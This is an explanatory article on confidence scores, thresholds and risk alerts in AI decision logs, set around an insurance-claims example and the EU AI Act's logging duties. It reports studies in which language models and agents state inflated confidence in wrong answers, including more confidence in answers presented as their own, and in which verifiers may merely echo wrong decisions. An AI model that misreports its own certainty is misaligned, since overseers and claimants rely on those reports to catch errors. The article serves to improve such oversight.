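# Confidence scores and risk alerts in AI decision logs: calibration, thresholds and how both degrade in use

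## What an AI decision log records, and what the law asks of it

An AI decision log is an automatic record of an AI system's decisions and related events, such as alerts, human reviews and version changes. Organisations keep these logs for systems that decide too many cases for people to check each one. Many logs include a score for how confident the system was in each decision, and many systems raise an alert when that score or another signal crosses a limit. Auditors and regulators judge the system partly by these records. How much they can rely on them depends on what the scores measure and whether the scores still mean the same thing after a year of use as they did when the provider tested the system.

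### One log entry

Take an insurer whose AI system decides claims. One entry in its log, for a claim for physiotherapy costs, might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:22:07 |
| Input reference | Claim 48213, with pointers to the invoice and the policy |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Output | Refuse |
| Confidence | 0.70 |
| Threshold in force | 0.80 |
| Alert | Refusal of treatment costs at a score below the threshold |
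| Reviewer | No. 17; opened 15:05, closed 15:09; refusal upheld |
| Final outcome | Wrong: the insurer paid after an appeal, 1 December 2026 |

The input reference points to the documents instead of copying them, which keeps personal data out of the log, but the reference breaks if the documents are moved or deleted. The model version matters because a provider can replace a model suddenly, and an accuracy figure pooled across two versions may be wrong for both.

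The confidence score is the number a system records to indicate how likely its output is to be correct. Here the output is a refusal, so a score of 0.70 means a 70% chance that refusing is right, if the score behaves like a probability. It may not, since systems produce these scores in quite different ways. The score also does not measure how much a mistake would hurt the claimant.

A threshold is the score at which a case starts to be handled differently. This insurer lets the system's decision stand at 0.80 and above and sends everything lower to a person. Every log entry should record the threshold because operators change it. A claim scored 0.78 goes to a reviewer if the threshold is 0.80, but the system's decision stands if the threshold is 0.75. An auditor who finds only the score cannot tell which threshold applied.

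A risk-situation alert is a logged notice that a case, or a pattern of cases, meets a condition defined in advance as a possible sign of harm. Claim 48213's low score was enough to send it to a reviewer, but the alert also required a refusal to pay for treatment. Other alerts are based on patterns across claims, such as one that fires when refusals in a region double within a week.

The final outcome is whether the decision was correct, as far as anyone has established. It comes last, in this case eight weeks after the decision, and many claims never get one because nobody appeals or checks. It should be recorded separately from the reviewer's verdict, which can be wrong. Reviewer 17 upheld this refusal after four minutes, but the refusal was incorrect. Copying that verdict into the outcome field would have counted the claim as a success.

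Some entries record events other than decisions. If the insurer lowers the threshold to 0.75 in November, the log should record the change, with the time and the name of whoever ordered it.

### Calibration and the claims example

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often decisions are correct, so that 80% of the decisions logged at 0.8 turn out correct. Checking this requires the outcomes of many decisions with similar scores. A single wrong decision at 0.95 is not evidence against the score, because one in twenty decisions at that score should be wrong.

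The insurer's system is the worked example from here on. It decides 10,000 claims a week and logs its confidence that each decision is correct. The example uses only four scores to keep the arithmetic short, and at launch the decisions at each score are exactly as accurate as the score implies.

| Logged confidence | Claims per week | Correct decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 |
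| 0.85 | 2,500 | 2,125 | 375 |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 0.55 | 500 | 275 | 225 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,800 | 1,200 |

The average logged confidence is 0.88 and the system is right 88% of the time, so the calibration is perfect. The system still makes 1,200 errors a week. The insurer can use calibrated scores to estimate how many errors each band contains, but not to identify which claims are wrong. The band at 0.95 contains as many errors as the band at 0.70 because it contains six times as many claims. With the threshold at 0.80, as in the sample entry, 675 of the 1,200 errors lie above it and no reviewer sees them. A real insurer could read the first two columns straight from the log, but would have to work to learn any of the figures in the last two.

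### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines mainly by listing products and uses in its annexes. It divides responsibility for this between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, who uses it. An insurer that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

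The rule itself is short. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Their logging capabilities must enable the recording of events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations that may result in the system presenting a risk, or in a substantial modification of it;
- facilitating post-market monitoring, which is the provider's own collection and review of experience with the system in use;
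- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page defines a substantial modification, beside the article's text, as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. One reason to include a version field in every log entry is that, without it, it is hard to tell from the log when such a change took place.

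Article 12 refers to "events" and does not mention confidence scores. It lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as systems that search for a face in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, concludes that the data to record must follow from the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. The provider therefore chooses the indicator, which may be a confidence score for every decision or only a flag for unusual inputs. Article 12 does not rule out either design, provided that the recorded events serve the three purposes.

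### What "presenting a risk" means

The first purpose depends on the term "presenting a risk", which the Act borrows from general product law. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an AI system presents a risk when it is a "product presenting a risk" under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's market surveillance regulation, insofar as the risk is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The borrowed definition covers a product that could harm these interests "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable", given its intended purpose and the normal or foreseeable conditions of its use.

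That is a comparison and sets no numerical limit, so the 1,200 weekly errors in the claims example do not settle whether the system presents a risk. The type of error matters a good deal. Overpaying for a dented bumper affects nobody's health or rights, while refusing to pay for treatment a patient is entitled to may affect both. The level of error people had accepted for this use also matters. If the insurer and its provider justified the system on the basis of 1,200 errors a week and it now makes 2,000, they have a reason to ask whether it has gone beyond what is acceptable. The score and the alerts are supposed to help somebody notice that increase.

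Once a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system's compliance with the whole Act. If it finds a breach, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, or sooner if other EU product law sets a shorter limit.

### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives in full the deployer's own duties, which apply before any authority is involved. Under paragraph 5, the deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. If it has reason to consider that using the system according to those instructions may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and it must suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the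 provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The duty to suspend therefore depends on the deployer having a "reason to consider" that something is wrong. An insurer that monitors only average confidence and the number of alerts will find no such reason while both stay level, regardless of what happens to the claims. The quality of the indicators is thus a legal matter for the deployer as well as a technical one for the provider.

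Under paragraph 6, the deployer must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for insurance claims. The appeal over claim 48213 took eight weeks, but a dispute that goes to court can easily last longer than the minimum. An insurer that deletes entries as soon as the law permits will then lose the score before it learns the outcome, and can never compare the two. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" give an auditor some ground to ask for longer retention.

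Both paragraphs have separate rules for financial institutions. Where EU financial services law already regulates their internal governance, complying with those governance rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring obligation, and they keep the logs as part of the documentation that the same law requires. The monitoring concession does not mention suspension or incident reporting.

It is uncertain whether Article 26 applies to the insurer in the example. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling. An insurer whose use of AI is not listed still answers to a supervisor. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, issued an opinion on AI under existing insurance law that proposes a framework including record-keeping and human oversight.

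### When the duties apply

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products (Annex I). The wording of both articles is unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments to either.

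Article 79 kept its starting date, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page gives as 2 August 2026. So for well over a year, authorities have a procedure for systems that present a risk, while the logs best suited to revealing that risk remain voluntary under the Act.

The European Union regulation also exempts high-risk systems on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private insurer could therefore put a listed system into service in November 2027 and run it for years without an Article 12 log, as long as the design did not change significantly.

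More detail should come before the first date. The Commission must adopt guidance on the post-market monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, and the Act also provides for guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26. Either set of guidance could narrow the provider's choice of indicator.

### What the two logging standards add

Engineers will probably get more from two technical standards than from Article 12. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers AI system logging. The European one, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, comes from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one fits it to the Act. If the Commission cites the European standard in the EU's Official Journal,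 a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

Under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can contain a timestamp, a source identifier, a code for the event type, the data itself and a severity marker. The sample entry for claim 48213 fits this scheme. The refusal is what the draft calls an inference event, the data can include the score, and if a reviewer had reversed the refusal, that would have been a "user override event". The draft gives threshold violations as an example of a trigger for conditional logging. It also groups logging triggers into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and places model drift and inputs from outside the system's intended domain under automated monitoring.

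None of this makes a confidence score compulsory. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the draft's clause on what to log: details of errors, how they were handled, and context such as times and component identifiers. A wrong refusal with a confidence score of 0.95 produces no error code, because the software itself ran correctly.

CEN's draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and also counts an expected change that fails to occur. Its examples include changes in the accuracy of a system's predictions. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% among claims logged at 0.95 is therefore an event, even though every entry looks the same as before. The insurer needs to know the claims' outcomes to record this event, but the draft's account of traceability does not clearly require them. It calls for logs that let an authority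 or provider verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and ran within its intended purpose. A system can meet both conditions while getting more claims wrong over time.

Clause 5.5.2 of the same draft covers the events most relevant here, those that help analyse hazardous situations that may relate to a system "presenting a risk". A provider choosing alert conditions will need the full text, which CEN sells, for the requirements under that heading. The draft also links log retention to the severity of harm. If a hazardous situation causes irreversible harm, logs must be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. For disputed medical claims, that could take much longer than six months.

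Both texts can still change. Smith reported on 5 June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft international standard, the last stage before publication, and that the European draft had entered its enquiry, when national bodies comment. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives 27 July 2026 as the end of that enquiry. The German standards body DIN lists the German edition of 24970 in its *Artificial intelligence* entry as a project based on the final draft. The European editions are due to be published on 30 May 2027 (prEN 18229-1) and 14 June 2027 (24970), about half a year before the first legal deadline.

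The international draft requires the provider to explain and justify in the technical documentation, as applicable, its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. A provider that relies on a confidence score would have to justify the score there, starting with how the system produces it.

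## Where the confidence number comes from

Two systems can log 0.70 for the same claim even though the numbers measure different things. One may be the output of a network's last layer, and the other a figure that a language model wrote when prompted to state its confidence. Neither can be read as the probability of a correct decision until someone has compared it with outcomes. The origin of the number matters because different kinds of score fail in different ways, and some are no longer available when an operator moves to a newer model.

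### Scores calculated inside the model

Suppose that the insurer's system is a classifier, a network that chooses between fixed options, here "pay" and "refuse". Its last layer produces a raw score z for each of the k options, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

The log records the highest of these values as the confidence. Raw scores of 1.25 for "refuse" and 0.40 for "pay" would produce the 0.70 in the entry for claim 48213. If training had made every raw score twice as large, the system would make the same decisions and rank the claims in the same order, but it would log 0.85 for this claim. That is above the threshold of 0.80, so no reviewer would see the claim. The formula does not determine the right scale, and the usual training objective favours wider gaps between raw scores on examples that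 the network already classifies correctly. This is one reason classifiers are often overconfident.

The values also add up to 1 for inputs that fit none of the options. If somebody sends a vet's bill to a health insurer by mistake, the classifier still outputs "pay" or "refuse", possibly with high confidence.

Face-matching systems log a similarity score. A network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, and the system calculates how close two lists are, often as the cosine of the angle between them. A similarity of 0.70 measures that closeness, not a 70% chance that the photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on how many people the system searches. If one in 100,000 pairs of different people scores above the cut-off, a border gate that compares one traveller with one passport will rarely produce a false match, but a search through a million photographs will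 produce about ten. Even if the search also finds the right person, ten of the eleven hits are wrong. The threshold that a police force sets for such a search is also a similarity score, even if the software displays it as a percentage. An auditor needs to know the database as well as the score, and can find it in the reference-database field that Article 12 requires for remote biometric identification.

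Language models offer a third source. They produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and they calculate a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y to an input x is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe it as the natural extension of classifier confidence to generated text:

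p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the answer is the single token "refuse", the product of the token probabilities works much like a classifier's score. In longer texts, the product shrinks with each token. If every token has a probability of 0.97, a ten-token letter scores 0.74 and a forty-token letter scores 0.30, even though the longer letter isn't necessarily more likely to contain a mistake. The common remedy is length normalisation, p(y | x)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens. It gives both letters 0.97, which makes them comparable, but that score describes an average token rather than the decision.

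A confidence number can also mislead when the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model may divide its probability among the three, so each looks doubtful even though the answer is not in doubt.

### Confidence stated in words

An operator can also prompt a language model to write down how likely its answer is to be correct. This works for almost any task and needs no access to the model's internals. But the result depends on how the prompt is phrased, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it does not separate whether the model has usable information about its own uncertainty from whether the number it writes reflects that information. They also report that instruction-tuned models express significantly more confidence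 in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own than when the user supplies it.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of eleven models on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% in their preferred answers, and 79% of those answers were correct.

That nine-point gap is an average of overconfidence and underconfidence. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 71%, but 45% of its answers were right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance test, GPT-o3's stated confidence averaged 76%, and 98% of its answers were right. The logic puzzle figures are rough because only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, but the same pattern appears in a test the researchers built to isolate difficulty.

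In that test, LifeEval, a model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It estimates the age at death and gives the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability, so the researchers could vary the question's difficulty without changing its subject. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, where the true figure was 92.0%. Confidence changed with difficulty, but much less than accuracy did.

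This hard-easy effect makes confidence thresholds less reliable. The model's overconfidence on hard cases puts some wrong decisions above the threshold, and its underconfidence on easy cases puts some correct ones below it. If an insurer's model behaved this way, reviewers would check simple dental bills while disputed disability claims went through without review. The average confidence in the log could still match the average accuracy.

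Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer did better on LifeEval. Their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, was 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Some of this advantage may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had another model check the answers, and it found that about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific life-table values. After they removed every suspicious answer, a difference remained, with an ECE of 0.044 for the reasoning models and 0.133 for the others. For three of the five reasoning models, however, at most 45 questions were left.

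All eleven models date from 2024 to mid-2025. The reasoning models were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3. The chat models were Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. OpenAI, for one, has since released GPT-6. The figures are therefore good evidence of the kind of error to look for, but not of its size in a system that an insurer buys today. Even among these models, results differed so much from one task to the next that no single correction would have suited them all.

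Stated confidence is also coarse. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval answers, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Because scores bunch at these values, raising a threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 can send many more cases to review, while raising it from 0.81 to 0.84 may change almost nothing.

Token probabilities rarely fall on round numbers, but they are not clearly better than stated confidence. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and both Llama models, and stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE in most cases. They acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair to token probabilities, because the models had reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is very likely to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. A claims system that drafts its reasons and then prints "refuse" has the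 same defect, because the probability of "refuse" mostly measures whether the word agrees with the draft.

### Repeated samples, probes and verifiers

Another method is to run the same request several times and log the share of answers that agree. If seven runs out of ten refuse claim 48213, the score is 0.70. The score measures how stable the answer is, so a model that applies the wrong policy clause on every run will score 1.0, as will one whose settings allow no randomness. The method also multiplies the computation for each decision by the number of runs, and ten runs allow only a few distinct scores.

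For free text, the operator can group the answers by meaning and then calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ qₘ ln qₘ, where qₘ is the share of answers with meaning m. The entropy is zero when all answers mean the same thing, and its maximum depends on the number of meanings. Seven refusals and three approvals give 0.61. A higher value means less confidence, so an auditor who took 0.61 for an ordinary confidence score would interpret it in the wrong direction.

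Runs can disagree for two reasons that call for different responses. The invoice may be illegible, in which case the insurer should ask for a better copy. Or the model may lack a fact, such as the current tariff for physiotherapy, in which case somebody should look it up. Neither the agreement rate nor the entropy shows which reason applies. Lin and colleagues cite work in which a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could distinguish questions that have no answer from questions that a larger model could answer. The operator needs access to those activations to train a probe, which in practice means running a model whose weights are available.

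A verifier, which needs no such access, is a separate model, or a separate call to the same model, that receives the finished decision and estimates whether it is right. Michael and colleagues tested something close to this in one of their question sets. They gave models ready-made answers, 52% of them true, described these in the prompt as the models' own earlier answers, and asked for the probability that each was correct. GPT-o3 gave an average of 54% and had an ECE of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96% and had an ECE of 0.45. A verifier's score therefore needs the same testing as the score it checks, and adding a verifier to a claims system may only give wrong refusals a second high score.

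### Scores for an agent's whole run

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A claims agent might read the invoice, look up the policy, search for a treatment guideline and then decide. The log could record a confidence score for every step, but the insurer wants to know whether the final decision is right.

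Multiplying the confidence scores of the steps does not generally give the probability that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues show this with an example in which two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail otherwise. A confidence of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. The product is correct when each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did, but a step's own score usually doesn't measure that. The possible error grows quickly with the number of steps. For two steps that are each right 90% of the time, the run's success rate must be between 80% and 90%. For fifty steps that are each right 98% of the time, the product is 0.36, but the true rate could be anything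 from 0 to 98%.

These calculations assume that one failed step ruins the run. Many agents can retry, which makes the step scores an even weaker guide to whether the run will succeed. When Lin and colleagues measured real runs of up to 50 steps with four models, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid the agents' overconfidence late in the runs.

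A score can use data from the whole run instead. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) condensed the token probabilities from every step into 48 features, such as how much the confidence varied within a step and how it changed between steps. A simple logistic model, trained on runs with known outcomes, turned these features into a probability of success. They tested the method on eight benchmarks and compared it with simpler scores, including the agent's stated confidence and the average token probability at the last step.

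On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.656 and the new score had an ECE of 0.031. Most of that improvement came from matching how often the agent failed overall. The new score was only slightly better at identifying which answers were failures. Its discrimination is measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.644. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose more, from 0.593 to 0.706. On the simple factual questions of SimpleQA, a rescaled last-step score had almost the same ECE as the new method, 0.071 against 0.068, so an insurer with short, routine claims might gain little from the extra work.

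The type of tool also affects the score. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They then took the questions that the model got wrong with and without the tool, and compared its average confidence in those wrong answers:

| Question set and tool | No tool | Tool, by prompt only | Tool, after training to use it |
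|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, while a code interpreter lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Confidence in wrong answers also stayed above 0.86 in every setting but one, so the score was still not safe to use with the code interpreter. Search did improve accuracy, which rose on Natural Questions from 15.5% without it to 43.1% after training. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy may well have shrunk as a result,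 but the remaining errors became harder to spot by their scores. The experiments covered models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and Xuan and colleagues leave open how the effect changes with size.

They also trained agents with rewards for honest confidence, and one result shows why a system shouldn't be judged by its calibration alone. On a set of verified factual questions, the reward with the heaviest penalty for miscalibration cut the 3-billion-parameter agent's ECE from 0.610 to 0.027, while accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.2%. A different reward, under which any correct answer earned more than any wrong one, gave an ECE of 0.192 and an accuracy of 36.6%.

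For an agent that acts, a useful score would predict early on that a run is going to fail. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter agent state, at every step, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. He trained it on the actual outcomes of recorded runs in three simulated settings, and measured how well the scores separated successful runs from failed ones:

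| Setting | Before training (AUROC) | After training (AUROC) | Step number and output length only (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld, text games | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Before training, the stated confidence was close to guesswork. Training helped in all three settings, and success became about 4.3 times as common as average among the tenth of steps with the highest confidence. But long runs tend to fail, and the step count alone (last column) predicted failure better than the trained score in two of the three settings. After Hathidara statistically removed the influence of step number and length, the trained scores still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so they contained some information that step number and length did not.

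In a further test on live runs in ALFWorld, the trained agent's score was lower from the first step for tasks it would go on to fail. The score was much worse at separating good attempts from bad attempts at the same task. For a claims agent, a score like this would help identify difficult kinds of claim, but it would be less useful for detecting whether a particular run had gone wrong.

### Which scores an operator can still get

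An operator who rents a model through a provider's interface gets only the numbers the provider returns. For several of the newest models, these no longer include token probabilities.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request must leave out the token-probability settings unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. An operator who wants token probabilities from OpenAI's current family therefore has to use one of the first three with reasoning switched off. The same rule applies to the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, so an operator can still sample a reasoning model repeatedly but cannot adjust how much the samples vary.

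Google began offering token probabilities (logprobs) for its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user later reported in the developer forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked until that day now returned an error. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a fault. The reply said that it was intended and that Google no longer returns token probabilities for its 3.X models.

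Anthropic has never provided token probabilities, according to an article published by O'Reilly. The article attributes such restrictions largely to fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. It oversimplifies in stating that OpenAI stopped returning token probabilities with GPT-5. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, though some requests for alternative tokens failed with server errors.

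A change of model can remove the confidence score from a working log. One developer, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, had used token probabilities to score answers drawn from retrieved documents, but lost that score after moving from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini. An insurer in that position could prompt the model for a stated confidence and record it in the same field. The log would still show an unbroken column of numbers between 0 and 1, and a chart of weekly averages would not show that the later numbers measure something else.

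Operators who run open-weight models can read every probability. Zhang and colleagues' method needs access to probabilities, so they tested it on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and several open-weight models. For many of the newest closed models, the practical options are stated confidence, repeated samples and a verifier.

Providers' documents are little help in choosing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a calibration figure. The researchers describe their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 report did include calibration, and most benchmarks already supply the correctness judgments needed to calculate it, so providers omit it mainly out of habit. A published figure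 would give a buyer a starting point but could not replace a test on the insurer's own claims, because Michael and colleagues' results varied so much from task to task.

### What to log with the score

A bare 0.70 is therefore not enough for anyone who reads the log a year later. The entry should also state what kind of score it is, how the system obtained it and what happened to it before it reached the threshold. Many operators pass the raw score through a calibration map, a function fitted to past outcomes that turns, say, a raw 0.85 into 0.70 because only 70% of decisions with that raw score were correct. For claim 48213 the additional fields might look like this, with a second column for an insurer that uses a language model:

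| Field | Claim 48213, classifier | Same claim, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score type | Softmax value of the chosen option | Stated confidence |
| Raw value | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Calibrated value | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration map | None in use | Version 4 |
| How obtained | Last layer of the network | Prompt version 12, one request, low reasoning effort |
| Model version | 3.2 | Provider's exact model name and date |

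The log needs to include the calibrated value because the system compared that value with the threshold to decide whether a person would see the claim. Logging the raw value as well lets an auditor apply a new map to old entries. The auditor may not be able to recover the raw value from the calibrated one, because a map can turn several raw values into the same calibrated value.

The entry should include the prompt version because a small change in wording can shift stated confidence even when the model stays the same. For repeated samples, it should include the number of runs, the temperature and the rule for deciding that two answers agree. For a verifier, it should include the verifier's own model and prompt. For an agent, it should include the number of steps and the tools used. The step count is easy to record, and Hathidara's results suggest that it alone may predict failure as well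 as the score.

Missing scores need their own value in the log. Hathidara counted any step without a readable confidence figure as 0.5. In one of his comparisons on WebShop, only 8% of the untrained agent's outputs contained a readable figure, so the near-random result probably reflects missing numbers more than bad ones. An insurer that fills gaps with 0.5 would cautiously send all those claims to review, but its log would show very uncertain decisions where the system had given no score.

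## Testing whether logged confidence is calibrated

A calibration test compares logged scores with outcomes. For each case, the tester needs the score from the log and a judgment of whether the decision was correct, which usually requires someone to reopen the file. Labelling cases therefore takes a lot of work, and a small or badly chosen set of them can make a well-calibrated score look miscalibrated, or the reverse.

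### Deciding what counts as correct

The tester should define "correct" before looking at any scores. Suppose the claims system pays a physiotherapy bill of €400 in full when the policy covers only €250. The system was right to pay but paid the wrong amount, so the insurer has to decide whether the confidence score applies to the decision to pay or to the amount.

The easiest definition to apply counts every decision as correct unless an appeal overturns it. This includes wrong refusals that nobody appeals and overpayments, which claimants have no reason to complain about. A better definition counts a decision as correct if a senior assessor, who has the whole file but does not know the system's decision, reaches the same result.

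Some tasks have a ready criterion for correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that for free text, the tester has to reduce each response to right or wrong, which loses detail. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also allows grades between 0 and 1. With such grades, a calibrated confidence score matches the expected grade. The paper warns that automated graders can be biased or mistaken, and that repeating the grading does not reveal all such errors.

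Wrong labels distort the result. If assessors misjudge a random 5% of cases, a band that is really 95% correct will appear 90.5% correct, and a calibrated score of 0.95 will look overconfident. Having two assessors judge part of the sample separately at least shows how often they disagree.

### Drawing the labelled sample

The sample should be a random draw from all logged decisions, including those that scored above the threshold and were not reviewed. Reviewed and appealed claims are easier to collect, but reviewed claims have low scores by design and appealed claims are mostly refusals.

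The cases must also be new to the system. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, warn that reusing a classifier's training data to fit a calibration map can make its calibration look better than it is. The tester should test the number that the system compares with the threshold. If that number is the average of a model's score and a verifier's score, the average needs its own test, because an average of calibrated scores is not generally calibrated.

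A random sample of 1,000 decisions from the claims system would include only about 50 logged at 0.55. The tester can instead draw 250 decisions at each of the four scores, as long as the overall figures weight each score by its share of the log.

Similar cases provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. If a clinic sends ten invoices on the same template and the system misreads all ten for the same reason, they amount to little more than one observation. Dey and colleagues had the same problem with several answers to one prompt, so they treated the prompt as the unit of sampling.

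### Plotting a reliability diagram

The claims system was perfectly calibrated at launch, so a faulty score makes a better example. Suppose the insurer also has a smaller system for travel claims, which logs only two scores, and labels 1,000 of its decisions:

| Logged confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 |
| All (mean 0.78) | 1,000 | 770 | 0.77 |

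A reliability diagram plots accuracy against logged confidence, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The point for 0.90 lies below the diagonal (overconfidence), and the point for 0.60 lies above it (underconfidence). A small bar chart under the plot should show how many cases each point represents.

Most systems log scores with many different values, so the tester has to group them into bins, and the resulting calibration diagram can depend heavily on the grouping. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows three drastically different diagrams of the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, made with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins.

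The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sets the bins from the data, assuming that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls. Suppose 100 claims scored 0.70 are 72% correct and 100 claims scored 0.75 are 69% correct. The algorithm merges them into one group with an accuracy of 70.5%. It repeats this until accuracy never falls from one group to the next. Because testers don't choose the bins, two testers with the same data will get the same diagram.

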